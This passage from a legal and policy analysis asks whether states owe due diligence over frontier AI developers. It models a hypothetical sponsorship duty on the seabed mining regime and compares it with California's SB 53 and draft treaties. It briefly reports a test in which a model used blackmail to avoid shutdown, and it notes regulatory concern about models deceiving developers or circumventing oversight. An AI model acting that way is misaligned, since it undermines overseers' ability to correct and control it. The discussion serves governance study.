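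Smajic and Leite Neves da Luz, writing for Völkerrechtsblog, add that the common heritage principle has become customary law. If so, the United States would also have to share the benefits of mining fairly. They note that the American statute restricts damaging activities but does not include the precautionary approach, so complying with it alone would probably not satisfy customary law. The government could still impose stricter conditions on its licensees.

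Enforcement would be difficult in either case. The Chamber is open to parties to UNCLOS, the Authority and certain companies and other entities, so there is no obvious way to bring the United States before it. The 1972 London Convention on dumping at sea also leaves a gap. According to Mathlouthi, it excluded discharges from seabed mining because its drafters assumed a seabed regime would govern them.

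The Authority could ask the Chamber for a second advisory opinion. The Secretary-General's note proposing this to the Assembly named no state, but Antsygina considers the reference to the American route unmistakable. The Assembly was far from consensus in July, but Mathlouthi points out that the Council may request an opinion itself, as it did in 2010. An opinion could not bind the United States, though it could clarify how much Canada, the Netherlands and other parties must do about their own companies.

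### The limits of the Authority's leverage

The Metals Company has kept both of its treaty contracts while a subsidiary applies for American permits over much of the same ground, and NORI now has its contract until 2031. An international licence deters companies from going elsewhere only if they risk losing it by doing so, and the Authority has not yet made that risk serious.

Terminating the contracts would take away the group's exclusive rights, which the treaty's parties recognise, but it would also weaken the Authority. The Authority would lose its power to demand information from NORI and TOML, and Nauru and Tonga would no longer be answerable as their sponsors. According to the NUS Centre for International Law, the Authority has almost no power over another firm, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., which is seeking American permission without a contract or a sponsor.

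Member states may have more influence through their own companies. Under the American statute, an applicant for an exploration licence must show that it will have the necessary technology. UiT finds that the applicants rely heavily on foreign ships, engineers and research institutes. If the states concerned prohibited this help, they could delay the projects even though they have no power over NOAA. This would work only if enough of them acted, since an applicant could look for another supplier or a ship under a different flag. Most do not yet have the laws needed to prohibit such help.

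The Orders also show that a regulator needs a fair procedure for investigating suspected breaches as well as for punishing proven ones. The Authority had good reason to ask about the American applications, but it singled out two companies before explaining how the inquiry would work. This gave them a strong procedural complaint while the question of their conduct was still unresolved. An international body that supervised AI developers would face the same risk, which it could reduce by publishing in advance what evidence will start an inquiry, how long a company has to reply, and what happens if it refuses.

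## Do states already owe due diligence over AI developers?

States already owe due diligence over AI developers for some kinds of harm, but no court has recognised a general duty to supervise AI developers. Customary law requires states to prevent serious environmental damage across borders, even if they have signed no treaty. Lawyers disagree about whether it also requires states to prevent other harm that private companies cause abroad, including harm from cyberattacks carried out with AI.

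### Where the customary duty comes from

One of the earliest due diligence cases involved a private company. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, which the Confederacy used to raid Union merchant ships. In 1872 arbitrators held that Britain, a neutral state, had failed to use due diligence to prevent this. But as Ridings (2025) notes in *Due Diligence in International Law*, the 1871 Treaty of Washington, which set the terms of the arbitration, already referred to due diligence. The arbitrators did not have to derive the duty from general principles.

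The International Court of Justice expressed the idea more broadly in *Corfu Channel* (1949), after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. It held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The Court said that no state may "allow knowingly" the use of its territory to violate other states' rights. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026) derives two conditions from the judgment. The state must know of the potential harm, and reasonable action by the state must have a real chance of preventing or reducing it.

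Environmental law developed a related duty. The *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, concerned fumes from a Canadian smelter that damaged land in the United States. The tribunal held that no state may permit such injury if it is serious and shown by clear and convincing evidence. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the International Court of Justice called prevention a customary rule that originates in the diligence a state owes in its own territory.

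The International Law Commission set out the duty in detail in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. Under article 3, a state must "take all appropriate measures to prevent significant transboundary harm" or at least minimise the risk. Articles 2 and 6 would suit frontier AI well, because article 2 covers a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm, and article 6 requires the state to authorise hazardous activities in advance. A state that applied these articles to frontier AI would therefore need a licensing system. However, the articles are not a treaty, and article 1 limits them to activities that risk causing harm "through their physical consequences".

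### How the climate opinions tightened the standard

ITLOS gave an advisory opinion on climate change in May 2024, and the International Court of Justice gave another in July 2025. Both called the standard of due diligence "stringent" and required states to do their utmost, as the Chamber had required of seabed sponsors.

States can no longer treat due diligence as mainly a matter for their own judgment. *Doing the Utmost* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) traces this change through the two opinions. ITLOS held that the duty does not depend largely on a state's discretion (paragraph 257), and the Court held that judges must determine objectively what the duty requires (paragraph 300). Like the Chamber, the Court required both laws and vigilant enforcement.

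The Court also found that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the laws and regulatory measures needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction (paragraph 428). As with seabed sponsors, the wrongful act is the state's own failure to regulate. Granting licences to explore for fossil fuels may also breach a state's duties. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, calls the obligation to regulate private actors the "golden thread" of the opinion.

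As under the 2011 opinion, greater risk calls for greater diligence. States must also actively seek scientific information, so a government cannot avoid responsibility by staying ignorant. The Court made the standard depend on a state's capabilities, which the Chamber had not done in 2011. Richer states must do more, but poorer ones must still use all the means at their disposal. If the same approach applied to AI, the United States would face a stricter duty than a small country that hosts a single data centre.

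Subedi (2025) writes in *Interlinkages between human rights, climate action and due diligence obligations of states* that the Court appears to have turned a relatively soft principle into a powerful standard. But Ridings points out that neither tribunal explained what "stringent" diligence requires beyond ordinary diligence. States know that judges will examine their conduct closely, but they do not know what extra steps the judges will expect.

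The climate opinions already apply to AI developers because data centres use a lot of electricity, and the greenhouse gases from generating it are covered like any other private emissions. States' best-established duty of due diligence over AI companies therefore concerns their emissions rather than their models.

### Is there a general duty to prevent harm abroad?

Lawyers often ask whether due diligence is a duty in its own right or only a standard for judging how well a state performs another duty. Several states argued before the International Court of Justice that it was a duty in its own right. The Court described it as "a standard of conduct", which, according to a Verfassungsblog post, clearly rejected their argument. Ridings, who leads the International Law Commission's current work on the subject, thinks the climate opinions left the legal character of due diligence open.

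This question matters less for AI than it may seem, because even if due diligence is only a standard, it could still apply to a general rule that states must not let anyone use their territory to harm other states. Leonhard Kreuzer's work combines the two positions. Writing with Heike Krieger and Anne Peters in 2020, Kreuzer described due diligence as "necessarily ancillary" to some other obligation. Kreuzer's *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace* (2024) treats harm prevention as a general customary rule that also covers cyberspace.

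The best argument for a general rule comes from sovereignty. A state has the exclusive right to govern its territory, so other states may not send police or inspectors there to stop a danger. In the 1928 *Island of Palmas* arbitration, Max Huber reasoned that this right carries an obligation to protect other states' rights within the territory. His reasoning does not depend on whether the danger comes from a smelter or a computer.

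The case law gives this argument less support than its advocates suggest. *Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* (2023) reports that Albania had conceded the obligation in *Corfu Channel*, so neither side argued it and the Court did not explain its source. The case also concerned ships' established right to pass peacefully through the channel. *Pulp Mills* dealt only with environmental law. In *Bosnia Genocide* (2007), the Court expressly declined to decide whether states have a general obligation to prevent others from violating international law (paragraph 429).

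The narrower view is the better account of the law at present. A customary rule needs general practice that states accept as legally required, and most of the practice comes from particular fields. The 2011 opinion is open to the same objection, because the sponsoring state's duties come from UNCLOS. In the climate opinions, judges used the Chamber's standard in another field, but they applied it to duties that already existed. The International Court of Justice extended the duty of prevention to the climate because the climate is part of the environment, and that reasoning does not cover a foreign hospital's computer network.

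Even on the narrower view, specific rules cover some harm involving AI. UN Security Council Resolution 1373 obliges states to prevent people from preparing terrorist acts in their territory, whether or not those people use an AI model. The Genocide Convention also obliges states to prevent genocide, and human rights treaties oblige them to protect people's rights. But each of these duties applies only to its own subject, and none requires states to supervise AI developers generally.

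### Cyberspace as the closest test

Governments have argued for years about whether states owe due diligence over cyberattacks. Attackers are often private, they can do harm abroad without sending anything physical across a border, and the state where they work may be the only one able to stop them.

In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed on a voluntary norm that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for ..." involving information technology. According to UNIDIR, the experts' 2021 report treats a state as having knowledge if it is aware of such an act or someone has notified it in good faith. The state should then take reasonable and feasible steps to stop the act, but need not monitor all online activity in its territory.

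*Unpacking due diligence in cyberspace* found that by 2023 more than 25 states, including France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, considered due diligence in cyberspace legally binding. Argentina and Israel denied that it was binding, and New Zealand was not yet convinced. The United Kingdom argued that states' description of the norm as non-binding counted against a customary rule. The United States had not identified enough state practice to support a general due diligence obligation in international law.

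Most states that favour a binding duty in cyberspace relied on *Corfu Channel*, and only Costa Rica and Norway referred to transboundary harm. This weakens any attempt to extend the climate opinions to AI, because the stringent customary standard in those opinions applies to the duty to prevent transboundary environmental harm.

The American position is a further obstacle, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in the United States. A court would hesitate to recognise a customary rule that the country most affected had not accepted, even though such a rule does not need every state's agreement. Later UN talks did little to resolve the disagreement. Digital Watch reports that the EU, Switzerland, Canada and others were disappointed that a late draft from the five-year process did not adequately reflect discussions of due diligence.

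### The International Law Commission's project

The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in May 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings as special rapporteur, the member who prepares its reports on the topic. Her first report, dated March 2026, reviews material from the late nineteenth century onwards and identifies questions for the Commission to examine. The Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026)* records that members discussed the report in plenary but mentions no draft rules. The next session begins in April 2027.

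Members of the Commission have already warned against using environmental law as the model for other fields. Oyarzábal (2026), in *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, urged the Commission to work out which elements different fields share before generalising from the field with the most practice. The International Law Association, a private body of lawyers, ended its own study because it could not find a workable method for comparing fields.

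Oyarzábal suggested separating three ideas that courts and states often confuse. A broad rule against allowing harmful activities would be the foundation, the duty of prevention would apply that rule to the environment, and due diligence would be the standard for judging compliance. If the Commission adopted this structure, AI could come under the broad rule even if it didn't count as an environmental hazard. But Oyarzábal thought it too early to take a firm position on whether due diligence is itself an obligation.

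### What writers on AI claim

*Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security post from the non-profit Partnership on AI, says that international law "arguably" obliges states to exercise due diligence when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents in their territory. Agents are systems that can act on their own, for example by running code or making purchases. The duty would cover both malfunction and misuse, and it would protect companies and individuals abroad as well as foreign governments.

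The post is right to say only that states "arguably" already owe due diligence over AI developers, because whether a general duty exists is disputed. It explains what such a duty would mean for AI but does not address that dispute. It also acknowledges that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state, and that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm.

Julian Luo's 2026 paper *From Compute to Coercion* is more cautious. It concerns influence operations, cyberattacks and surveillance that may pressure another state through many small acts, none serious enough to count as force or to be clearly unlawful intervention. Luo proposes that states meet their due diligence obligations, "where applicable", by regulating the companies that supply computing power. These companies might have to identify customers, keep records, report certain high-risk activity and sometimes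 cut off access. How much a supplier had to do would depend on the likely harm, what was known about the risk and how much control the supplier had.

Luo therefore offers a way to carry out a duty but does not claim to prove that the duty exists. The proposal would be useful even if governments adopted it purely as policy. It would work less well for downloadable models, because users can run many of them on their own machines without a cloud provider.

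### Would the duty cover harm from AI?

The two main sources of customary law would apply to AI in different ways.

| | *Corfu Channel* | The 2001 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Acts that violate another state's rights | Significant harm through physical consequences |
| What the state must know | That the harm is occurring or likely, and perhaps what it ought to have known | The risk, which it must have assessed in advance |
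| Link with the state | Someone uses its territory | The activity is in its territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control |
| Main doubt about AI | Whether this is a general rule | Whether damage done through software counts |

A state's knowledge is easiest to establish when another government has warned it. Suppose country A tells country B that criminals are using a developer's servers in B to attack hospitals in A. If B does nothing, A has a strong argument under *Corfu Channel*, at least if the rule extends to cyberspace. It is much harder to argue that B should have discovered the attack itself. The court did not presume that a state knows everything that happens in its territory, and the UN's cyber norms do not require constant monitoring.

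A stricter test would also cover what the state ought to have known. Ridings's 2024 outline of the Commission's topic notes that the word "knowingly" appears in the English text of *Corfu Channel* but not in the French. Oyarzábal wants the Commission to examine this test more closely, because better technology increases what a state can be expected to know. A government that tests frontier models would then find it harder to claim ignorance than one that does not. Without some duty to investigate, governments would have a legal incentive not to test.

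A state may be able to foresee a type of harm without predicting the particular act, although Just Security is right that unpredictable agents make foreseeability harder to prove. The post mentions Anthropic's report that its model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in a test scenario to avoid being shut down. Once a developer has published such a result, its government has notice that agents may act against their users' interests, but it does not know from this that a particular agent will harm someone abroad.

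The harm threshold excludes more cases. If an AI system shut down a foreign power grid and people died, the harm would be serious enough, but lawyers could still dispute whether it resulted from the "physical consequences" of developing the model. False news stories, stolen data and lost jobs fit the 2001 articles poorly. Some might violate another state's rights and fall under *Corfu Channel*, but many would not. Kreuzer would count non-physical and cumulative harm, but describes economic harm as only an emerging category.

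In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice accepted that an activity insignificant on its own can still engage the duty of prevention, which gives some support for adding small harms together. Luo raises a similar concern about many minor operations that together put pressure on a state. But greenhouse gases accumulate in one atmosphere, where scientists can measure them. Nobody has a comparable way to add up the effects of disinformation on another country's politics.

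Territory is a hard test to apply because a company based in one country may train its model in a second and sell it to someone in a third, who uses it to attack a fourth country. Each of the first three states controls part of the process. Customary law does not make any one of them responsible for supervising the whole process, and each could reasonably argue that another was better placed to act.

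If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, its home state may in practice be unable to control how the model is used afterward. Any useful duty would then have to apply before publication, when the state could still require tests or refuse permission. Oyarzábal notes that a strictly territorial idea of due diligence may not suit cyberspace and other problems that have no clear location. Control over the source of the risk would be a better test for AI, but states have not agreed to use it in place of territory.

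### What a treaty would add

A treaty could name the state responsible for each developer, as a sponsorship certificate does for each seabed contractor. Other governments would then know which state to warn and whose laws to examine. The state hosting the data centre might have duties too, but those would not excuse the licensing state from its own.

A treaty could also require states to test models and pass on warnings before any harm occurred, even if they had not settled whether international law contains a general duty to prevent harm abroad. Under customary law, states can argue about whether they should have known of a danger and whether the harm was significant enough.

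An AI treaty could also provide a court for disputes. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction, so an injured state with a good argument may have no court to hear it. The treaty would need its own equivalent of the Seabed Disputes Chamber, because a duty alone would not bring an unwilling state before judges.

An AI treaty would not bind countries that refused to join, but it might still affect how their conduct is judged. In the climate opinion, the Court said that a state that complies fully with the climate treaties probably also meets its customary duties in substance, while a non-party that does not cooperate in an equivalent way must show that its policies meet them (paragraph 314). An AI treaty could set a similar benchmark for non-parties, but only if they already owed a customary duty that it could help to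 measure.

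## What would a sponsorship duty for frontier AI require?

No government has accepted a duty to sponsor frontier AI developers, so the clauses described here are hypothetical. They apply the Chamber's rules to AI and change them only where AI differs from seabed mining. They cover private developers, since a state that trained its own models would need no sponsor.

### Which state would sponsor a developer?

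A state's freedom to refuse sponsorship does little harm on the seabed, because a company without a sponsor may not work in the Area. But an AI developer whose government declined to sponsor it could carry on as before, and the government would avoid the duty. An AI treaty would therefore have to begin by requiring each party to prohibit frontier training on its territory, and by its companies abroad, unless a party to the treaty had sponsored the developer.

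The sponsor could be the state where the developer is incorporated, the state whose nationals control it, or the state that hosts its computers. Incorporation is the easiest to check, and the state of incorporation can fine the company or withdraw its licence. But a company's owner may be in another country, as with NORI and TOML. A controlling state should therefore co-sponsor, as UNCLOS provides, and the AI treaty should define control, which UNCLOS leaves undefined.

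California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, treats companies as affiliates if one controls the other, or if the same person controls both, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law uses this definition to add up a group's revenue. A treaty could use it to identify the parent company, but would still have to specify what share of the votes or what power over appointments amounts to control.

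The state that hosts the computers has no counterpart on the seabed, where no state has territory. The treaty should cover it, because it can send inspectors into a data centre or cut off the electricity. But a developer may rent computers in several countries, and a host may know nothing about the model. Hosts would therefore be better suited to a narrower duty to register large data centres, stop them from serving unsponsored developers, and carry out orders to halt.

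*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests similar rules for data centres. Operators with more than, say, 1,000 specialised chips would need a licence, could not sell computing power to unlicensed AI firms, and would have to report customers training frontier models.

The treaty would have to bring in the several developers already at work. The seabed regime had the same problem with its "pioneer investors", who had registered before the Authority adopted its nodule regulations. They received contracts through a simplified procedure, and the states that had certified them then had to bring their laws into line with the regulations if necessary (paragraphs 81 and 220). Governments could admit existing AI developers in the same way, preferably with a deadline for the legislation.

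### Which activities would count?

The duty should cover training, use inside the company, and release. It would need a threshold to exclude ordinary research. SB 53 applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Trager and colleagues give 10²⁴ as an example, a hundredth of that figure.

Computing power is only a proxy for danger. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that regulating specific capabilities would be more direct. But developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, when it may already be possible to steal. The proxy also gets worse as better algorithms achieve the same results with less computing power, so an international body would have to revise the computing threshold regularly.

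A sponsorship duty would need to cover a developer's internal use of its models, which is the easiest part to overlook because customers don't see it. The Chamber extended sponsors' duties to the disposal of mining waste at sea because it was so hazardous, and the same reasoning applies when a developer uses its most capable model to write code or run experiments before releasing it. If a model evaded its developer's control, it might well do so at this stage. SB 53 already requires the largest developers to explain how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk of "a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". A version of Illinois's SB 315 published by the Illinois General Assembly uses the same words.

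The duty would not cover products that other companies build on a released model, much as the duty in the 2011 opinion does not cover a smelter on land. The country where such a company operates would regulate it under ordinary law. But the developer's own safeguards against misuse are part of the release, so the state that licensed the developer would still have to supervise them.

### What would the certificate commit the state to?

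An AI certificate would name the developer, its parent and every licensing state, and would commit each state to:

- exercise due diligence to make the developer comply with the treaty, the international safety standards and its licence
- assist the international body that supervises developers
- keep suitable laws and administrative measures in force, including for models that remain in use after the licence ends

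Due diligence would require the state to supervise developers properly, not to guarantee that nothing goes wrong. The state might have met this duty even if an employee stole a model, as long as security was strong and officials had inspected it. The state's conduct would be hard to defend if officials had never checked.

The last commitment goes somewhat further than the seabed rule, which requires a sponsor's measures to cover a contractor's obligations after exploration ends. Unlike a mining machine, a model can keep running on other people's computers after its developer has closed.

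International standards would be the minimum, as they are for seabed mining, and a state could add stricter requirements, such as an annual audit. The treaty should also provide that stricter safety rules never conflict with it, as UNCLOS does for environmental rules.

Governments would first have to agree on minimum standards, even if these were only a short list of tests and security measures. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their approach to incorporating international standards, but it does not specify which standards or require developers to meet any. A state that signed an AI certificate today would be in the same position as a seabed sponsor waiting for the Authority's mining regulations.

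### How well do the direct obligations carry over?

Each of the six direct obligations has an AI counterpart, though some of the matches are poor.

| Seabed obligation | AI counterpart | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Assist the Authority | Give international inspectors access to records, test results and data centres | Good in law, but states would fear for their secrets |
| Apply precaution | Act on plausible signs that a model is dangerous | Good, if states agree which signs count |
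| Apply best environmental practices | Require the best current safety and security practice | Fair, because companies largely set the practice |
| Ensure that the contractor guarantees it can obey emergency orders | Make the developer prove that it can carry out a halt order | Good for models on the developer's own servers, poor for downloadable ones |
| Provide a route to compensation | Let victims, including foreign ones, sue in the state's courts | Good on paper |
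| Ensure environmental impact assessment | Assess the risks before training starts | Weak, because there is no agreed baseline |

Inspection would be politically hard because an inspector who can judge a model's safety may also learn how to copy it. Trager and colleagues would have national regulators handle most contact with companies, while an international body checked the regulators. The seabed regime is more intrusive because the Authority supervises contractors itself. An AI treaty could start with the less intrusive arrangement and send international inspectors to a company only after a serious incident.

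A precautionary duty needs an agreed list of warning signs. Developers find some fault in almost every model they test, so without a list the Chamber's phrase "plausible indications of potential risks" would be too broad to apply. One good candidate is a type of "critical safety incident" in California's SB 53, in which a model deceives its own developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires the developer to report such an incident. A precautionary duty would also require the state to respond, perhaps by ordering more tests or suspending internal use.

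The best current practice may also be inadequate. RAND, a research organisation, has defined five levels of security for AI models. Belfield reported in 2024 that no company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal syndicates or its own employees from stealing a model. A state that required only the best security then in use would have left models open to theft. The treaty should therefore combine a rising standard with fixed minimums.

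The seabed rule on halt orders is close to what AI regulation needs. An AI developer would have to show, preferably in a drill, that it could stop a training run, end internal use of a model and cut off customers' access. None of this works once the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), so the state would have to act before then.

Victims would seek compensation through the state's courts, but SB 53 gives people injured by a model no new right to sue. Only California's attorney general can sue for the law's penalties, although the law leaves victims' other legal rights intact. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) finds no private right to sue in the Illinois bill either.

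Of the seabed duties, risk assessment fits AI least well. Seabed contractors compare a mined zone with an undisturbed one, but AI has no similar baseline and no accepted unit for measuring the chance of a catastrophe. Tests can show that a model helps novices with dangerous biology more than its predecessor did, but experts may still disagree about how much more likely an attack has become. Timing the assessment is also difficult, because the capabilities that most need assessing do not exist until training is under way.

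Belfield proposes that developers submit a "safety case" before a large training run, as nuclear operators do for their power plants. It would argue that the run was acceptably safe and set out the model's expected capabilities, the security arrangements and a plan for testing. Developers might eventually need regulators' approval to proceed. The safety case would at least record what the developer expected, so that officials could stop and ask questions if the model proved more capable than that. Repeated tests during training would do more good than the initial safety case. French thought the same about seabed monitoring, and the argument is stronger for AI.

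### Would American law be "reasonably appropriate"?

Suppose that the United States had signed certificates for its frontier developers. Would its law in December 2026 satisfy the Chamber's test?

The federal government would be the responsible party, because a treaty binds the United States as a whole and international law treats the conduct of California or New York as that of the country. The government would have to rely on state laws, since no federal law licenses frontier developers. It could do so because UNCLOS calls for measures that are reasonably appropriate "within the framework of its legal system", and the Chamber allowed each sponsor to take account of the characteristics of that system (paragraph 229). Carahsoft's *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a guide from a government technology supplier, describes the Illinois law as a guardrail until Congress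 sets a national standard.

Three states have passed relevant laws, but only California's is in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but its audits do not begin until 2028. A sponsor's measures must already be in force, so these two laws do not yet qualify. The three laws are also similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that Illinois closely followed the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's law and New York's amended one.

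SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The table compares these rules with the Chamber's criteria.

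| Criterion from the 2011 opinion | California's SB 53 | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Public laws, as well as any private agreement | A statute, with published safety frameworks | Yes |
| Enforceable obligations | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | Partly |
| Administrative measures to secure compliance | Officials review incident reports but have no power under the statute to inspect | Partly |
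| Assistance to the international body | Officials may pass reports to federal and state bodies; the statute does not mention foreign or international ones | No |
| Action on plausible signs of danger | The developer must report some signs, but officials need not act | Partly |
| Means to carry out emergency orders | No power to halt training or use | No |
| Assessment before the activity starts | Required by the time of release, not before training | No |
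| Regular review | Yearly recommendations on key definitions from January 2027 | Yes |

The table leaves out another problem with SB 53. A Californian developer must obey a framework it wrote itself, whereas a seabed contractor must obey rules the Authority wrote. The statute lists ten subjects for the framework, including how the developer sets its danger thresholds, but does not say where the thresholds should be. A company with a vague or lenient framework could therefore comply fully with the statute. The Chamber's whole approach assumes that the state holds the company to an outside standard.

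The penalties also look small. The maximum of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large, and the leading companies earn far more than that threshold. Illinois can reportedly fine developers up to $3 million for repeat violations.

A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less faces no civil penalty under the penalties section, even if it fails to report an incident. This exemption can cover a new company that has raised billions from investors and trained a very capable model but has not yet sold anything. The Chamber's rule that a contractor's obligations must be enforceable has no exception for low revenue.

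There is a respectable case for SB 53. The Chamber left sponsors much discretion over their legislation, and it suggested active supervision without requiring it. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and they may know more than any inspector. Its reporting rules would also give officials the warnings they need to act under other laws. A court applying only the general duty of due diligence might hesitate to call a new and fairly detailed statute unreasonable.

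The case fails on the direct obligations, where a state has less discretion. Officials cannot order a halt, so they cannot make the developer show that it would obey one. SB 53 also does not require an assessment before training. The standard of due diligence rises with risk, and California's legislature found that frontier models could contribute to catastrophes, including biological attacks and loss of control. It would therefore struggle to defend a system that leaves supervision mostly to the companies. For these reasons, American law in December 2026 would probably not be "reasonably appropriate".

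The newer laws will narrow the gap. Illinois will require developers to report incidents to its emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). More importantly, developers will have to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states, and *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (Cooley, 2026) calls it a move from transparency to verification.

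The Illinois audit resembles Nauru's original plan for independent monitors hired by the company, but Illinois requires its audit by statute, which avoids the Chamber's objection to private agreements. The auditor can only report what it finds, so stopping a danger would also require officials who can order changes.

The federal government could also lose the state measures it relied on as evidence of diligence. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the United States would itself be responsible for losing that evidence. Congress could instead build on the state laws. SB 53 already lets California accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reports, and a federal statute could add licences, inspections and the power to halt.

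### Certifying countries instead

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies. It would certify a jurisdiction that had adopted the international standards and could reliably enforce them. Other countries would enforce the system through trade. They could refuse goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and refuse to sell specialised chips to those jurisdictions.

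The proposal draws partly on aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but it does not ground airlines. If the American regulator finds a country's oversight inadequate, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. Because so many airlines want to fly there, governments have a strong reason to keep their own regulators effective. The proposal also draws on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering and tests whether a country has the required rules and whether they work in practice.

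Certification can be enforced before anyone is hurt. Under the seabed model, a careless sponsoring state owes no compensation until its carelessness causes damage, and proving that may take years. An uncertified country would lose trade at once, without anyone having to prove causation. Trager and colleagues would strengthen this by requiring countries to restrict trade with uncertified countries in order to be certified themselves, so that they enforce the rules by default instead of having to find the political will each time.

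Unlike certification, a sponsorship duty makes the licensing state pay if its own failure causes damage, and it ties each company to a named state. Trager and colleagues leave compensation to national liability laws. Under certification, if a generally competent regulator ignored warnings about one developer, the certifying body could do little except downgrade the entire country, which its members might well think excessive.

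Exclusion is also least credible against the countries that matter most. The United States would fail the sample standards in the 2023 proposal, because none of its three state laws licenses companies, training runs or data centres. But a country that banned goods made with American AI would cut itself off from many of the most capable systems. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical products, and that their stronger version could collapse if a few key markets left.

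The two designs would work better together. Certification could specify what counts as "reasonably appropriate", a phrase the Chamber left vague. If auditors reported that a country had no inspectors, its government could not later claim ignorance. A careless state might treat its certificate as a complete defence, so a treaty should make certification only evidence of diligence. Under Belfield's version, only countries with a certified regime could import the most advanced chips, which would give a licensing state an incentive to comply before any damage occurred.

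### A ban that binds states within their jurisdiction

The most detailed draft treaty with a comparable duty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would oblige each party to prohibit and prevent such work "within their borders and jurisdictions". Each party would also agree "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to carry out a training run above 10²⁴ operations.

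This clause partly replaces a sponsorship certificate. It gives a state duties for every company on its territory, so a government could not avoid them by declining to sign for a particular developer. But if a company is incorporated in one country and trains its model in another, both states might have jurisdiction, and the clause does not establish which one is responsible.

The draft also seems to require more than due diligence. "Prevents" suggests a duty to achieve a result, so a secret training run might put a state in breach even if it had searched carefully. The Chamber read the equally strict word "ensure" as a duty of conduct, and a tribunal might do the same here. Article IV gives that reading some support because it requires a state that discovers a prohibited run to report and halt it, which implies that the drafters expected some runs to escape notice at first. If the drafters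 want a state to be in breach however carefully it searched, the text should state this explicitly.

Under the draft, training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would be lawful if American and Chinese inspectors at the site approved them in writing. The developer's state would first have to report the plan to a technical body and provide access to all the code and data. Inspectors could not take data away, and the body could order a pause if the model began to show worrying abilities. A licensing treaty could borrow these rules, which are a fuller version of the access, assessment and halt duties in the construction above. It could not borrow the draft's limits, because the draft bans training above 10²⁴ operations and California's law begins to apply only at 10²⁶.

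Enforcement would be fast and potentially severe. Under the agreement described in MIRI's *Summary*, a state would have five days to answer an inquiry. If it had broken the agreement, it might face closer monitoring, sanctions or the loss of its AI hardware, and in an emergency other states could attack the facility. The summary doesn't mention compensation, which is consistent with the draft's purpose, since the preamble includes a warning that superintelligence would kill everyone.

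The executive council that judges violations would at first consist of the United States and China and act by consensus, so either country could apparently block a finding against itself. A seabed sponsor has no such protection, because the Authority can challenge its measures before judges the sponsor does not control.

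## Would AI developers seek out lenient states?

A small AI company can already move to a more lenient country, but the largest developers probably cannot leave the United States or China without their government's permission. In 2011 the Chamber worried about companies that set up subsidiaries in developing states in the hope of lighter regulation. The states that matter most for frontier AI have the money and expertise to supervise their developers strictly but may not want to.

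### Where the chips and developers are

A frontier developer needs chips, electricity, skilled staff, capital and customers. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China and about 18 per cent in all other countries combined. A chart by Poleg, last updated in August 2026 and based on Epoch's database of notable models, attributes nearly all estimated frontier training compute to the two leading countries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance are Chinese.

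The United States is also far ahead of China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

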